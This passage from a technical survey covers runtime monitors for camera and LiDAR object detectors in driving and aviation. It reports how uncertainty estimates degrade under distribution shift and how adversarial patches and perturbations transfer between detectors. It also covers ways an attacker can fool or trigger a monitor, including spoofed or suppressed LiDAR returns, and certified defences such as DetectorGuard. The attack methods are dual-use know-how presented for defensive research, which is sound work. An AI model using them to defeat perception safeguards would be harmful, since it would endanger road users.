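| One network, recalibrated | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The ensemble did best on most measures, and its lead was clearest under strong distortion, but every method's uncertainty estimates became less reliable as the distortion grew. Doubling the width of a single network did not produce the same benefit, so the ensemble's advantage does not come simply from its size. An ensemble of five networks was enough for most of the gain.

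The recalibrated network used temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a number fitted to ordinary images. This worked well on ordinary and slightly distorted images but much less well on strongly distorted ones. On shifted advertising data, it gave worse probabilities than no recalibration. An alarm threshold fitted to ordinary data may also become unreliable when the data shift.

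### Detectors that predict their own uncertainty

Harakeh and Waslander extended the question to object detection in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors* (2021). They trained DETR, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN on COCO to predict a position and a variance for each box. They then tested the detectors on distorted COCO images and on images of the same classes from another dataset, OpenImages.

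As with the classifiers, the uncertainty estimates got worse under shift, sometimes with little change in accuracy. With the training loss that Harakeh and Waslander recommend, DETR's mAP was 0.400 on COCO and 0.393 on OpenImages. But the calibration error of its predicted box positions rose from 0.007 to 0.017, and the error also more than doubled for the other two detectors. A monitor that relied on these uncertainty estimates would have become less accurate even though the detector worked about as well as before.

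The predicted variance of ghost detections rose with unfamiliarity. It was lowest on COCO, higher on shifted images and highest on images with none of the trained classes. But when a box from RetinaNet or Faster R-CNN had an IoU below 0.5 with the real object, its predicted uncertainty tended to fall, rather than rise, as the placement got worse. Harakeh and Waslander suggest that these detectors learned their variances mainly from boxes with an IoU between 0.5 and 0.9.

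They scored the boxes that the detectors reported and sorted them into correct, duplicate, misplaced and ghost detections. Missed objects had no variance to evaluate.

### Real and simulated weather on the road

In *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024) tested a true ensemble on single objects cut out of the BDD100K driving images. They trained separate networks to classify each object and to place a box around it. The training set had 25,248 cut-outs in seven classes, and the ordinary test set had 4,867.

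They then prepared several kinds of shifted test images:

- 1,517 cut-outs from KITTI, recorded in Germany with a different camera;
- 2,000 from Canadian drives in bad weather, mostly snow;
- the ordinary test images with simulated light or heavy rain or fog;
- 438 unusual examples of familiar classes, such as concrete mixers and people sitting or bending.

The next table shows results for ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most robust of the three architectures tested. The ensemble had five networks, and the dropout method used 20 passes through one network.

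| Test images | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, ensemble | Accuracy, dropout | ECE, one network | ECE, ensemble | ECE, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 96.1% | 95.4% | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| KITTI | 96.5% | 97.1% | 96.8% | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Real bad weather | 92.8% | 95.7% | 93.6% | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| Light fog | 91.2% | 91.8% | 90.9% | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
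| Heavy fog | 83.0% | 84.2% | 81.6% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.035 |
| Light rain | 85.0% | 88.1% | 85.4% | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Heavy rain | 72.9% | 77.5% | 69.7% | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| Unusual objects | 89.5% | 91.3% | 85.4% | 0.057 | 0.044 | 0.067 |

In heavy simulated rain, the ensemble's error rate rose from 3.9% to 22.5%. Its average confidence fell from at least 95% on ordinary images to between 76% and 79%. That range follows from the accuracy in rain, because average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. A monitor needs confidence to fall when errors rise, as it did here. But a threshold that rejected few ordinary images would probably reject many more in the rain.

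The ensemble classified 91.3% of unusual objects correctly, a far higher share than in heavy rain, but its calibration error was over three times as large. Rain and fog alter the whole image, whereas an unusual object, such as a seated pedestrian, may appear in an otherwise ordinary scene.

Bad weather in real images did much less harm than simulated rain. The training set contained 1,950 cut-outs in snow and 1,896 in rain, but only 36 in fog. Simulated rain still reduced accuracy more than simulated fog, so it probably did not look much like the real rain in the training set. The tests on KITTI, real weather and unusual objects used only two classes, so their results are less directly comparable with those of the seven-class tests.

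The ensemble placed boxes slightly more accurately than one network in most conditions, but in heavy rain its average IoU with the true boxes was 0.768, against 0.769 for the single network. The spread of its boxes was a poor guide to their errors in every condition, with a calibration error of 0.299 on ordinary images and between 0.267 and 0.344 on the others. Dropout's calibration error was 0.171 on ordinary images but reached 0.296 in heavy rain. Diet and colleagues conclude that heavy fog harms box placement more than heavy rain does. This was not true of a single ConvNeXt-Tiny, which had an average IoU of 0.784 in fog.

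Every cut-out contained one main object, and the researchers removed objects less than 30 pixels wide. The networks always had to give a class and a box, so the study cannot show how often an ensemble would detect a pedestrian the primary detector missed.

### One network with randomly skipped blocks

In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) tested complete detectors on the drawings, tattoos and bad-weather images of COCO-O. Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction had raised recall by only 5 percentage points on the same collection, compared with 20 on ordinary images.

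Their method works in networks built from residual blocks, which add a correction F to their input x. On each pass, the method randomly skips some of these corrections:

output = x + (b / p) × F(x)

Here b is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and dividing by p keeps the average output unchanged. Running the network up to 20 times on the same image gives different results. Every run uses the same trained weights, so the method only approximates an ensemble of separately trained detectors, which might disagree more.

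Müller and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged class probabilities. The table gives mAP followed by entropy.

| Images | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8x | RT-DETRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary COCO | 0.266 / 0.646 | 0.491 / 0.0091 | 0.437 / 0.092 |
| Bad weather | 0.161 / 0.944 | 0.407 / 0.0099 | 0.380 / 0.094 |
| Paintings | 0.147 / 1.100 | 0.376 / 0.0102 | 0.395 / 0.099 |
| Handmade objects | 0.085 / 1.260 | 0.259 / 0.0101 | 0.263 / 0.114 |
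| Cartoons | 0.088 / 1.134 | 0.201 / 0.0103 | 0.217 / 0.107 |
| Sketches | 0.059 / 1.111 | 0.194 / 0.0103 | 0.200 / 0.104 |
| Tattoos | 0.054 / 1.375 | 0.148 / 0.0110 | 0.135 / 0.122 |

When the detectors went from ordinary images to tattoos, mAP fell by 80% for Faster R-CNN, 70% for YOLOv8x and 69% for RT-DETRx, while entropy rose by 113%, 21% and 33% respectively. Dropout gave nearly the same results, with Faster R-CNN's mAP falling by 76% and its entropy rising from 0.796 to 1.569.

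The weak response of YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx may indicate overconfidence, as Müller and colleagues suggest, but the way entropy is calculated also contributes. Both detectors give each of COCO's 80 classes a separate probability, and the entropy is an average over all 80. If a detector is unsure about only one class, the average cannot exceed 1/80, or 0.0125. YOLOv8x's average was already 0.0091 on ordinary images, so it had little room to rise.

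Faster R-CNN's entropy did not track its errors closely either. It was almost the same for paintings and sketches, although mAP was two and a half times as high on the paintings. For RT-DETRx, bad weather reduced mAP by 13% but raised entropy by less than 3%. The entropy also covers only boxes that passed a confidence threshold, so if distortion makes a detector miss the difficult objects altogether, the remaining boxes may still have fairly low entropy.

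### Complete ensembles

Fewer studies have tested ensembles of separately trained detectors under shift. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) trained six copies each of a camera-based and a LiDAR-based detector on nuScenes. Even on ordinary data, the ensembles had lower mAP than single detectors (0.332 versus 0.383 for the camera and 0.508 versus 0.545 for LiDAR), and their confidence scores were slightly less reliable.

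Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this to the grouping step. Traffic cones and barriers often stand close together, and the algorithm merged boxes that belonged to neighbouring objects. It also deleted every group with only one box, so it lost any object that only one of the six ensemble members found. The result is therefore better evidence about this way of combining boxes than about using disagreement in a monitor.

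Their main tests under distortion used single detectors with recalibrated scores. On ordinary data, isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, reduced the gap between confidence and the share of correct boxes to 3.0 percentage points for the camera and 1.9 for the LiDAR. Across ten kinds of camera and LiDAR distortion, the gaps grew to 7.4 and 7.1 points, still well below the 13.0 and 22.5 points without recalibration. Statistical guarantees calculated from ordinary data can also become invalid when conditions change.

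They then adjusted the scores according to how familiar each object's internal features were. This helped only slightly under distortion, reducing the gaps to 7.2 and 6.9 points. It helped more when they calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the gap fell from 5.1 to 3.6 points.

*Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tests disagreement more directly, using an ensemble of three networks that outline brain tumours in scans. Disagreement rose by 23% under severely uneven brightness and by 31% under severe blur, while one network's confidence hardly changed. The rise signalled that a scan was degraded, but disagreement became slightly worse at locating errors within the scan, with AUROC falling from about 0.87 to 0.86. These networks classify every point in the scan, so they can disagree anywhere, whereas object detectors can disagree only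 where at least one of them predicts a box.

### Three kinds of monitor for runway images

Dario and colleagues give the most complete account of monitors under shift, although none of their monitors is an ensemble. They sort monitors into three types and tested one of each:

- An operational design domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the specified landing approach. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and have a roll angle of at most 10 degrees.
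- An out-of-distribution monitor compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with the training images. It rejects the image if any of the four is extreme.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the internal features of each detection against stored ranges, as described earlier.

Dario and colleagues trained the detector, a small network called YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five others. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 further runways, with one runway per image. The first two monitors run before the detector, and the third runs after it.

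The last column of the table is calculated from the other three and shows how often the detector was wrong on the images the system accepted.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operational domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
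| Detector features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Domain and statistics | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| Domain and features | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| Statistics and features | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

The monitors of operational domain and image statistics did little better than rejecting images at random. The domain monitor rejected 23% of the images that the detector got wrong and 20% of those it got right, while the image statistics monitor rejected 20% and 19%. The feature monitor was more selective, rejecting 20% of the images that the detector got wrong and 8% of those it got right.

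The three monitors catch mostly different errors, but no more so than independent filters would. Their measured combined safety gain is 0.097, and three filters that rejected wrong images independently of one another would have reached 0.102. Dario and colleagues describe the monitors as complementary because their combined gain nearly equals the sum of the separate gains, although that sum would be 0.127 for all three.

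The feature monitor has nothing to inspect when the detector reports no box. At 78.1% recall and 86.9% precision, the detector missed about 484 runways and produced about 260 wrong boxes. Even if each wrong box was in a different image with a missed runway, nearly half of the missed runways were in images with no box. These figures are approximate because the recall implies misses in 21.9% of the images, slightly more than the 20.2% that the study counts as wrong.

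Dario and colleagues then distorted the test images in five ways at three strengths. The distortions did not change the aircraft's recorded position, so the domain monitor could not detect them. The next table gives safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, in that order, for the other two monitors.

| Distortion | Detector wrong | Image statistics | Detector features |
|---|---|---|---|
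| Brightness, mild | 0.281 | 0.238 / 0.043 / 0.572 | 0.066 / 0.215 / 0.085 |
| Brightness, severe | 0.605 | 0.605 / 0.000 / 0.395 | 0.204 / 0.401 / 0.098 |
| Defocus, mild | 0.246 | 0.073 / 0.173 / 0.267 | 0.055 / 0.192 / 0.082 |
| Defocus, severe | 0.616 | 0.616 / 0.000 / 0.384 | 0.130 / 0.486 / 0.154 |
| Fog, mild | 0.242 | 0.089 / 0.153 / 0.311 | 0.050 / 0.192 / 0.076 |
| Fog, severe | 0.293 | 0.281 / 0.012 / 0.666 | 0.080 / 0.213 / 0.090 |
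| Frosted blur, mild | 0.272 | 0.052 / 0.220 / 0.144 | 0.049 / 0.223 / 0.092 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 / 0.327 / 0.134 | 0.062 / 0.326 / 0.108 |
| Frosted blur, severe | 0.407 | 0.284 / 0.124 / 0.433 | 0.083 / 0.324 / 0.104 |
| Noise, mild | 0.319 | 0.319 / 0.000 / 0.679 | 0.039 / 0.280 / 0.114 |
| Noise, severe | 0.816 | 0.816 / 0.000 / 0.184 | 0.047 / 0.769 / 0.085 |

The monitor of image statistics achieved a residual hazard of zero here by rejecting practically every image. With mild noise, the detector was still right on 68% of the images, and the monitor rejected almost all of those too. Dario and colleagues consider such rejections acceptable because these distortions are rare in practice. Their operational design domain also excludes fog, so the monitor should reject a foggy image even if the detector finds the runway.

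Frosted blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, had the opposite effect. The monitor of image statistics rejected 19% of images both without distortion and with medium blur, even though the blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate.

The feature monitor failed most clearly under noise. With severe noise, it rejected 6% of the images that the detector got wrong and 46% of those it got right, so the detector was more likely to be right on the images the monitor rejected than on those it accepted. This is probably because the detector outputs no box when noise makes it miss the runway completely, which leaves the monitor with no features to reject, whereas a correct detection in a noisy image has unusual features and triggers an alarm.

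Using both monitors helps when the first lets many images through. With medium frosted blur, the residual hazard fell from 0.327 to 0.275, while the availability cost rose from 0.134 to 0.214. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitored system's availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

### Can disagreement estimate accuracy without labels?

A vehicle in operation has no reference boxes, so it cannot measure its detector's accuracy directly, but disagreement between models gives a lower bound on their average error. If two classifiers give different answers on 20% of images, at least one of them is wrong on each of those images, so their error rates add up to at least 20% and average at least 10%. The true average may be much higher, because disagreement does not reveal cases where both give the same wrong answer.

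*ODD* (2025) improves on a method that gives an upper limit on a classifier's error on new data. The method trains a second model, called a critic, to agree with the classifier on ordinary data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. If the critic can disagree widely on the new data, the classifier may be making many errors there. But some new images closely resemble ordinary ones, so the training pushes the critic to both agree and disagree on them. *ODD* estimates which images belong to this overlap and gives them less weight. It applies to classifiers. Because it needs a collection of new images, it is better suited to checking a fleet's recordings than to raising an alarm on a single frame.

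One can estimate an object detector's miss rate by treating a second detector's output as ground truth. For a camera detector compared with a LiDAR detector, the estimate is the share of the LiDAR detector's objects that the camera detector did not detect. This estimate is correct only if the two detectors miss objects independently. One can calculate its error from Cao and colleagues' nuScenes figures, described earlier.

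| Distance | Camera miss rate estimated from the LiDAR list | True camera miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 16% | 19% |
| 10–30 m | 33% | 43% |
| 30–50 m | 47% | 62% |
| Over 50 m | 50% | 77% |
| All objects | 37% | 54% |

The estimate is close for near objects, where both detectors work fairly well. Beyond 50 metres it is 27 percentage points too low, because the LiDAR detector often misses the same objects as the camera. The true miss rate rises by 15 points between the last two distance bands, while the estimate rises by less than 3. Bad weather could have a similar effect if it harms both sensors. The calculation also leaves out ghosts, which would add disagreement unrelated to missed objects.

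Other methods estimate accuracy from a single model. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025) use the candidate boxes that a detector produces before it deletes duplicates, in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*. They measure how closely the candidates match the final boxes in position and how confident the detector is in the overlapping candidates. On images with distortions of varying severity, this gave better estimates than earlier methods. The method can use evidence that is missing from the final boxes, but it estimates performance over a dataset and does not identify a particular missed pedestrian.

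*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates a radar detector's error rate by comparing its outputs with the mix of classes in its training data. Most estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true rate. That is accurate enough to help detect when a detector has started to fail on a third of its inputs, but not to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 5% one. For lane detection, *LanePerf* (2025) calls label-free evaluation "an open and underexplored challenge".

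### How fog limits a LiDAR surrogate

The geometric monitors depend on laser pulses returning to the sensor. The earlier tests were run in clear weather and with confetti, so they give no miss rate for real fog or snowfall.

A simple calculation shows how much fog could matter. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance over which a beam of light loses 95% of its strength. A laser pulse crosses the fog twice, once on the way to the obstacle and once on the way back. If fog weakens the laser about as much as visible light, then the strength of the return from distance R is proportional to:

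e^(−6R/V) / R²

Suppose a LiDAR can detect a dark obstacle up to 75 metres away in clear air. The table shows the distance at which it would receive an equally strong return in fog, and the highest speed from which a car could stop within that distance, assuming a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a total delay of 0.3 seconds.

| Visibility | Detection distance | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 75 m | 113 km/h |
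| 200 m | 41 m | 81 km/h |
| 100 m | 30 m | 69 km/h |
| 50 m | 21 m | 56 km/h |

These speeds are optimistic. The calculation assumes that enough beams hit the obstacle and ignores light that the fog reflects back to the sensor, which can hide a weak return. Wet roads also lengthen the braking distance.

Perception Simplex would miss obstacles beyond the reduced range without raising an alarm, so its speed limit would be safe only if the car lowered it to match the visibility. Certified control would stop the car, even on an empty road, because its certificate would have gaps. Snow also creates the conflict described earlier between ignoring snowflakes and keeping the few points that come from a real obstacle.

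### Which monitors fail together with the detector

Additional camera detectors are most likely to fail at the same time as the primary detector when the image has lost information. Diet and colleagues' ensemble of five networks made 25% fewer classification errors than a single network on ordinary images and 40% fewer in real bad weather, but only 7% fewer in simulated fog, whether light or heavy. Averaging the networks' answers could not restore details that the fog had removed from their shared input image.

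A monitor that inspects the detector's boxes is weakest when distortion causes many complete misses. Monitors of image statistics do not use the detector, so its misses do not affect them, but they also cannot measure how well it is working. For example, the detector might miss a seated pedestrian in good light, who would hardly change the brightness or the amount of edges in the image.

A LiDAR check should help most in darkness, with a defocused camera or with unfamiliar classes, but thick fog affects both the camera and the LiDAR. In such fog, slowing down gives more protection than adding another camera detector or a LiDAR surrogate, but the system needs a separate measurement of visibility to trigger the slowdown.

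## Deliberate attacks on the detector and its monitor

An attacker chooses an input that makes a particular detector fail, whereas fog degrades an image in the same way whichever detector processes it. The attacker may add a faint pattern to the whole image or place a printed patch over a small part of the scene. A hiding attack is one that makes the detector miss an object.

Miss rates from ordinary driving are a poor guide to how often deliberate attacks succeed. Suppose only one in a million possible coat patterns makes all three members of an ensemble miss the pedestrian wearing it. A randomly chosen coat would almost never cause this, but an attacker who has found such a pattern can cause it every time. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with provable limits on how strongly they react to small changes, describes harmful perturbations as easy to compute, although small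 ones rarely occur by chance.

Ferreira and colleagues expect attacks to fool general-purpose monitors and recommend monitors designed specifically for attacks. None of the object-detection monitors that Schotschneider and colleagues list captures attacks.

### Attacks that carry over to other detectors

An attack made against one network often works on others, an effect called transfer. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, measured it on 1,000 driving images from BDD100K, using six object detectors and five instance segmentation models, which also outline each object. They made a set of attacked images for each model, changing no pixel by more than 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, and ran all eleven models on every set. The table shows the results for the images made to fool Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone.

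| Model tested | Backbone | mAP, clean images | mAP, attacked images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (the target) | ResNet-50 | 0.302 | 0.002 | 99% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 0.287 | 0.022 | 92% |
| Mask R-CNN (segmentation) | ResNet-50 | 0.198 | 0.015 | 92% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 0.303 | 0.075 | 75% |
| RetinaNet | PVT (transformer) | 0.298 | 0.128 | 57% |
| Mask2Former (segmentation) | Swin (transformer) | 0.210 | 0.094 | 55% |
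| Faster R-CNN | Swin (transformer) | 0.318 | 0.170 | 47% |

The backbone mattered more than the rest of the design. RetinaNet lost nearly all its accuracy when it had the target's backbone, while Faster R-CNN lost about half with a different one. This is a concern for the ensembles described earlier that save computation by sharing a single backbone among their heads.

Separate networks with the same architecture and training data are also at risk. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) warns that an attack on one member will probably fool similar members too, and perhaps the whole ensemble. That paper and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) propose training the members to differ, so that fewer attacks fool several of them. An attacker can also target all the members at once. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in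 Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) cites earlier work in which such an attack defeated an ensemble of weak defences. All three papers concern classifiers.

How well a printed patch transfers between two detectors depends heavily on which detectors they are and which one the attacker targets. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of roadside pedestrian detectors, a patch made for YOLOv5 succeeded against YOLOv2 in 87% of cases. Patches made for YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN in only 4% to 30% of cases, and against the transformer-based Deformable DETR in 16% to 62%. Patches made for Deformable DETR succeeded against YOLO models in about 74% of cases. Developers should therefore test attacks made against the monitor as well as those made against the primary detector.

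*Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches made for convolutional detectors also affect transformer-based classifiers. The study did not compare these patches with random ones, so some of the errors may come from covering part of the object.

### Disagreement as a sign of attack

Chen and colleagues also built a monitor that compares a detector with a segmentation model. If the detector reports N_d objects, the segmentation model reports N_s, and they agree on the position and class of M objects, their consistency score simplifies to:

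C = 2M / (N_d + N_s)

A low score triggers an alarm. When the attack targeted one model of a pair, all 30 pairs reached an AUROC above 0.85, and most exceeded 0.95. Pairs with similar backbones could score as low as 0 under attack because the attack harmed both models but in different ways. For example, an attack on Faster R-CNN made it falsely detect far more riders and motorcycles than Mask R-CNN did.

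These attacks disrupted the whole scene. Hiding a single pedestrian would change the score much less. If both models find the same ten objects and the attack removes one from the detector's list, the score falls only from 1 to 18/19, or about 0.95. A threshold high enough to catch this would be impractical, since Chen and colleagues found that even 0.75 would cause false alarms on clean images. Comparing the lists object by object would reveal the missing pedestrian, unless the attack also made the segmentation model miss it.

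### How DetectorGuard works

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, designed a surrogate that comes with a proof against hiding attacks. It estimates where objects are and compares the result with the primary detector's boxes:

1. A network called BagNet turns the image into a grid of features, each calculated from an area of only 33 by 33 pixels.
2. A classifier examines overlapping windows of 8 by 8 features. It sets negative evidence to zero before adding up the evidence for each class.
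3. The surrogate combines the window scores at each position, ignores which class scored highest, and marks positions above a threshold as containing an object.
4. The comparator removes the marks inside each of the primary detector's boxes, because the box explains them.
5. If the remaining marks form a large enough cluster, the system raises an alarm and outputs no boxes.

The small areas limit how much of the grid a patch can affect. If the patch is p pixels wide, each area is r pixels wide and neighbouring areas are s pixels apart, the patch reaches at most this many features in each direction:

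⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

With p = 32, r = 33 and s = 8, the limit is 8, so the patch can affect at most 64 of the 2,304 features (2.8%) in a 416-by-416 image. A standard ResNet-50 calculates each feature from an area 483 pixels wide, so the same patch could affect most of its features. Setting negative values to zero prevents the patch from cancelling evidence from features it doesn't reach, though it can still erase the evidence in those it does.

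This kind of classifier is less accurate than an ordinary one and misses many objects. DetectorGuard tolerates these misses by accepting any box from the primary detector, even if the surrogate found nothing there.

### What the proof covers

The proof applies to individual objects in test images with known contents. It assumes one patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 0.6% of the image, at any position in a specified set. The patch can contain any pixel values, and the attacker can know everything about the system.

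An object is certified if the system detects it in the clean image and enough marks would remain to form a cluster under the worst possible patch at every permitted position. Certification guarantees that either the primary detector reports a box covering at least part of the object or the system raises an alarm. The box may have the wrong class. Taken literally, the condition could even be satisfied for a pedestrian by an overlapping box around a neighbouring car.

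The table shows the share of all objects that Xiang and Mittal could certify with YOLOv4 as the primary detector, using 500 images from each dataset. The last two columns show how much the defense worsens results on clean images.

| Dataset | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch on object | Average precision, without → with DetectorGuard | Clean images with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
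| Pascal VOC | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% | 0.929 → 0.924 | 4.0% |
| COCO | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% | 0.736 → 0.734 | 1.6% |
| KITTI | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% | 0.931 → 0.924 | 1.7% |

The certified shares are low partly because about 45% of the objects in COCO and KITTI are smaller than the patch. Large objects are certified more often. For example, about 60% of the dogs in Pascal VOC were certified against a patch close to them. An uncertified object may still be safe, since the lack of a proof doesn't mean that an attack would succeed.

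Average precision barely changed, but alarms on 1.7% of images would mean about 600 flagged frames an hour at 10 frames a second. Some of these alarms could be useful, because Xiang and Mittal counted every alarm on a clean image as false, even if the primary detector had missed an object in it. When they replaced YOLOv4's boxes with the reference boxes, so that no object was missing, the alarm rate on Pascal VOC fell from 4.0% to 0.9%.

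On COCO, the same replacement lowered the rate only from 1.6% to 1.2%, although YOLOv4 was set to find 60% of the objects. DetectorGuard therefore seems to catch few ordinary misses on COCO, and a system would need another monitor for them.

### ObjectSeeker and later defences

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) tries to recover the missing box instead of raising an alarm. It places 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out each side of the image in turn and runs an ordinary detector on the other side. Some of the resulting 120 masked images should contain all or part of the object but none of the patch. The method requires no information about the patch's size, shape or position.

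A box from a masked image joins the final list unless more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the full image. The system merges the remaining boxes that overlap strongly. This resembles the affirmative voting rule, except that the votes are one network's results on different parts of the image. The 60% rule also guarantees that if a box from a patch-free masked image lies within the object and covers half of it, the final output includes a box covering more than 30% of the object (0.6 × 0.5).

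The next table compares the two defences with the same primary detector, YOLOR, and a square patch covering 1% of the image. Any overlap with the object counts as success.

| Defence | VOC, patch far / close / on object | COCO, patch far / close / on object |
|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | 32.7% / 25.1% / 12.0% | 13.7% / 8.0% / 3.0% |
| ObjectSeeker | 61.9% / 49.8% / 21.5% | 44.6% / 31.8% / 18.1% |
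| ObjectSeeker, correct class required | 58.9% / 46.7% / 18.0% | 41.5% / 28.8% / 15.5% |

ObjectSeeker certified two to six times as many objects on COCO and VOC, but left about four fifths uncertified when the patch was on the object. It needs 121 passes through the detector. Xiang and colleagues reduced the delay to 40 milliseconds with eight graphics processors and other optimisations. DetectorGuard offers more protection if the computation available is less than about 20 times what the detector alone uses.

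Defences without a proof can do better than those with one against attacks that do not anticipate them. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared eleven defences for detecting people in images. Under one attack, YOLOv3's average precision was 0.322 without a defence, 0.685 with DetectorGuard, 0.692 with ObjectSeeker and 0.874 with NutNet, which has no proof. Average precision does not suit DetectorGuard well, because it scores boxes and DetectorGuard raises alarms. Attackers who knew the defence could get past many of the methods without a proof. PAD, one of these methods, remained fairly robust but took about 30 seconds per image.

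*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended certified alarms to images that earlier methods could not cover, including those the model misclassifies even without a patch. Its method, HiCert, works with classifiers, not object detectors. Proofs about a detector itself are still limited to small networks. The detection benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) used a much reduced YOLOv2 on 52-by-52-pixel images, and *LipSSD* (2026) concludes that formal verification cannot yet be applied to large detectors.

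### Larger patches and several patches

DetectorGuard's certificate limits the patch's size in pixels, so the physical size it covers shrinks as the car approaches. For a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 416 pixels wide, 32 pixels correspond to 1.8 metres at a distance of 20 metres but only 0.9 metres at 10 metres. A board one metre wide would exceed the certified size once the car was within about 11 metres. But printed patches tend to become less effective with distance. In photographs that Zheng and colleagues took of such patches, the detector's average precision for people rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased to 9 metres.

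Several patches are harder to defend against than one. In a test on 50 Pascal VOC images, DetectorGuard certified 8.7% of objects against one patch on the object and 3.1% against two of the same size. ObjectSeeker certified 5.1% in a test on 200 images with two patches that each covered 0.5% of the image. Both tests checked only a sample of the possible patch positions, so the true figures could be lower. Neither certificate covers faint changes to the whole image like those Chen and colleagues used.

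### Ghost objects and forced alarms

An attacker may want the car to brake for something that isn't there. DetectorGuard does not prevent this, because it accepts the primary detector's boxes even without support from the surrogate. Xiang and Mittal suggest rechecking each box with another robust classifier, but have no proof for this extension. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) found that a patch in the background produced ghost boxes limited by the size of the patch, whereas a patch on a real object could produce boxes about as large as the object. Checking for implausibly small boxes could therefore catch some ghost boxes.

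An attacker can also target the monitor. DetectorGuard's proof limits how much evidence for an object a patch can remove, but not how much it can add. A patch could therefore create a cluster of false evidence on an empty road and force an alarm. If every alarm stops the car, the attacker can stop it without fooling the primary detector. If the system ignores repeated alarms to keep moving, it may also ignore a correct alarm about a pedestrian hidden from the detector.

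The same conflict arises in ensembles. Under the affirmative rule, an attacker must fool every member to hide a pedestrian but only one to add a ghost. The unanimous rule reverses this, so fooling one member is enough to hide the pedestrian. Under the consensus rule with three members, the attacker must fool two in either case, but this gives little protection if the members share a backbone.

### Attacks on the second sensor

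Adding LiDAR does not automatically stop an attack. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) tested specially designed three-dimensional objects against a camera detector and a fusion detector, which combines data from several sensors. The objects still fooled both detectors in 53.7% of cases when the researchers replaced the camera detector with one the attack had not targeted, and in 66.2% when they replaced the fusion detector instead. Randomly changed objects fooled both in at most 13.9% of cases. Because a fusion detector also uses camera images, these results do not show how often an attack would fool both a camera detector and a separate LiDAR monitor.

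A geometric LiDAR surrogate should resist most printed patches, since a pattern on a coat does not change the wearer's shape or distance. An attacker could instead interfere with the laser measurements. False returns could make the car brake for an obstacle that does not exist, and checking the signatures in certified control would not detect them, because the sensor would have signed them. Suppressed returns could hide a real obstacle, such as a pedestrian, from Perception Simplex. With certified control, they would stop the car, which protects the pedestrian but gives the attacker another way to stop it.

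## What can be guaranteed, and what safety standards accept

Guarantees for a monitored detector differ mainly in their assumptions. A proof depends on the sensor and the scene fitting a mathematical model, while a statistical guarantee depends on future scenes resembling the ones already tested.

| Basis of the guarantee | What it can establish | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about a surrogate | The surrogate detects every obstacle of a specified kind | The sensor and the scene meet the proof's conditions |
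| Tests without failures | The failure rate is probably below a limit | The tests are independent and match real operation |
| Conformal prediction | Errors stay within a margin in a chosen share of cases | The calibration data and the new data are exchangeable |
| A reliable channel beside a possibly perfect one | Both fail together at most at a known rate | Engineers can justify the probability of perfection |
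| Transfer from a surrogate | A property of a simple model holds for the full system in most cases | The sampled conditions match real operation |

### Proofs about a surrogate

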